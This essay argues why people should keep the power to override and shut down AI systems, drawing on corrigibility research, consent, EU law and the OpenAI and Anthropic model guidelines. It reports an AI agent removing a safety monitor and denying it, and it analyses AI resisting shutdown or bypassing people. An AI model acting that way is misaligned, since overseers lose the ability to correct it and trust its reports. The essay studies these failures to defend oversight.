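People need an off switch mostly in case an AI's model of what they want is wrong. Some people think handing over these decisions is no problem, because if an AI has learned what people want, letting them overrule it would only allow them to make choices they would regret. That argument seems right, but only if the AI's model is correct.

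Another reply is that people's wants keep changing, so the AI will never finish learning what they are. This gives it a lasting reason to pay attention to people, but not necessarily to obey them. A company can track its customers' changing tastes for decades without letting them make its decisions.

A better reply is that an AI with a fixed goal and no doubts about it may be worse, because it would have a reason to resist correction from the first day. An uncertain AI would at least accept correction for some time, and its developers could use that time to look for faults. How useful that is depends on whether the faults show up before the AI becomes confident.

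### Confidence in the wrong model

Suppose an AI is 95% confident that its actions are good, but is right only 60% of the time because its model of people omits something. It is working with someone who errs 10% of the time. These are the average results of its choices, calculated with the same values of +2 and −2:

| | By the AI's estimate | In fact |
|---|---:|---:|
| Acting at once | 1.8 | 0.4 |
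| Letting the person decide | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The AI calculates a small gain from bypassing the person, but it actually loses 0.6 per decision. The mistake in its model also leaves it with no reason to let anyone correct that mistake.

Smitha Milli and colleagues studied this danger in 2017 and showed that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that works out what they want can do better than one that obeys. But it can do worse than an obedient robot if its model of the person leaves out something they care about or is wrong about how rational they are. Milli and colleagues suggested that robots should sometimes depart from orders but err on the side of obedience.

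An omitted feature is especially hard to correct because it changes how the AI interprets objections. The recommendation system might try to learn what its designers want but consider only different mixtures of revenue and viewing time. If they object that users are miserable, no mixture explains the objection well, so the system may conclude that the designers are confused. More objections will not help if the right answer isn't among the possibilities it considers. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Because the AI is unsure about the colour, it has a reason to consult people about it, but this gives it no reason to consult them about whether to make paperclips.

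Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that some programming errors can remove an AI's incentive to follow a shutdown command. He argued that shutdown should depend on as few things as possible working correctly, such as one small component that engineers can check separately, instead of the AI's whole model of human values. That would make the off switch more reliable, but someone would still have to decide when to use it, and if only people can make that decision, the AI has not fully replaced them.

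### Reasons to let people decide that do not depend on accuracy

An AI could in principle become better than people at predicting what they want, but there are still reasons to let people make some decisions themselves.

People may not have a preference until they have to choose, like the lawmakers in Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in the park. This is common when people decide whether to have children or change careers. They form a view partly by comparing the options and imagining living with each.

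Some experimental evidence suggests that choosing can create a preference. In a 2010 study by Tali Sharot and colleagues, people believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations whose names had flashed up too quickly to read. No names had actually appeared, so the choice could not reflect any preference they already had. Afterwards they rated the destination they had supposedly chosen more highly than they had before, but not when a computer had made the choice.

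This was a small effect in a very artificial situation, and an AI might be able to predict it. But if people find a career satisfying partly because they chose it, an AI that assigned everyone the right career would remove that source of satisfaction. The argument is much weaker for decisions such as how to time traffic lights, which hardly anyone wants to make.

Another reason is consent. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against her will wrongs her, even if the operation succeeds and she is later grateful. Her consent matters because it is her body, and correctly predicting that she would have agreed does not replace it.

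When a patient is unconscious and nobody knows her wishes, doctors usually ask a relative. But a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly only about 68% of the time. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using statistical predictions to help. Since the patient cannot decide, the case for having another person decide depends more on accuracy, and a machine might be more accurate. Some patients might still prefer a relative, and that preference would be worth respecting too.

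People can also consent to let an AI decide for them, as they do in a small way when they follow a navigation app, and they can normally change their minds later. Full replacement would leave no person able to correct the system, so people who consented to it could not withdraw their consent. A majority that consented would also be giving up that option for people who had never agreed.

Accountability is another reason not to hand these decisions over. People who lose a benefit or go to prison can demand an explanation from a human official and vote out or sue those responsible. Punishing software would satisfy few of them. But accountability requires only that someone answer for the system, not that a person decide every case. Ministers already answer for thousands of decisions they never see. Robodebt also shows that officials in charge don't always answer for mistakes promptly.

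### A legal right to human review

European law already limits how far an organisation can remove people from important decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions, such as refusing a loan, that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them. In cases of contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

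A company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends, but European data protection authorities say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

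The EU's AI Act will go further for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit. Under rules that do not yet apply, providers will have to design these systems so that people can override them, stop them and understand their limits.

The right to human review can be worth having even if reviewers are no more accurate than the system, because it lets people challenge a decision, which many value even when they lose. How much it helps depends partly on what kind of authority the reviewer has. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from economics between *formal authority*, the right to make a decision, and *real authority*, the ability to make it in practice. A reviewer who sees only a credit score, without the applicant's records and time to read them, has formal authority over the loan but little real authority. As AI systems become harder to follow,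 more human oversight could carry only formal authority.

### What developers ask of their models

Companies that build general-purpose AI have to decide how their models should act when instructions don't cover a situation. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within both. But OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* acknowledges that instructions will not cover every situation. In the rest, OpenAI wants its models to use good judgement while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

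*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing two ways a model can fail. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases nobody anticipated, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" takes the decision away from that person. OpenAI says the model should consider how someone might respond to more information or time to think, and raise this with them where appropriate, but should not treat a prediction of what they would decide as their actual decision.

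The new version also has a section on oversight, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises as requiring the model to remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. An AI that followed this would not disable its off switch, even when it calculated that doing so would be better.

Mowshowitz welcomes the section on oversight but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about hard cases. OpenAI has also turned its rule about controlling side effects, which would cover the vase, into a default that users can override. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety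 monitor and then denied doing so.

Anthropic relies more openly on judgement. In the constitution for Claude it published in January 2026, it explains that it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to writing strict rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. Yet Anthropic also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, above even its other ethical values. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or escape monitoring to get its way.

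Anthropic's main reason for prioritizing oversight is that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without detecting them. Milli and Carey described this situation. Anthropic therefore wants the model to prioritize oversight however confident it is in its own reasoning. This reason would weaken if people found reliable ways to check a model's values, and Anthropic expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows.

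OpenAI gives a reason that could still apply after such checks. Even before the revision, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) said that its models should not pursue the company's goal of benefiting humanity on their own, partly to protect people's autonomy. In one example from the new version, a user is about to send an angry email that they might later regret. Under OpenAI's approach, a model that was almost certain of the regret could warn the user, but the user would still decide whether to send the email.
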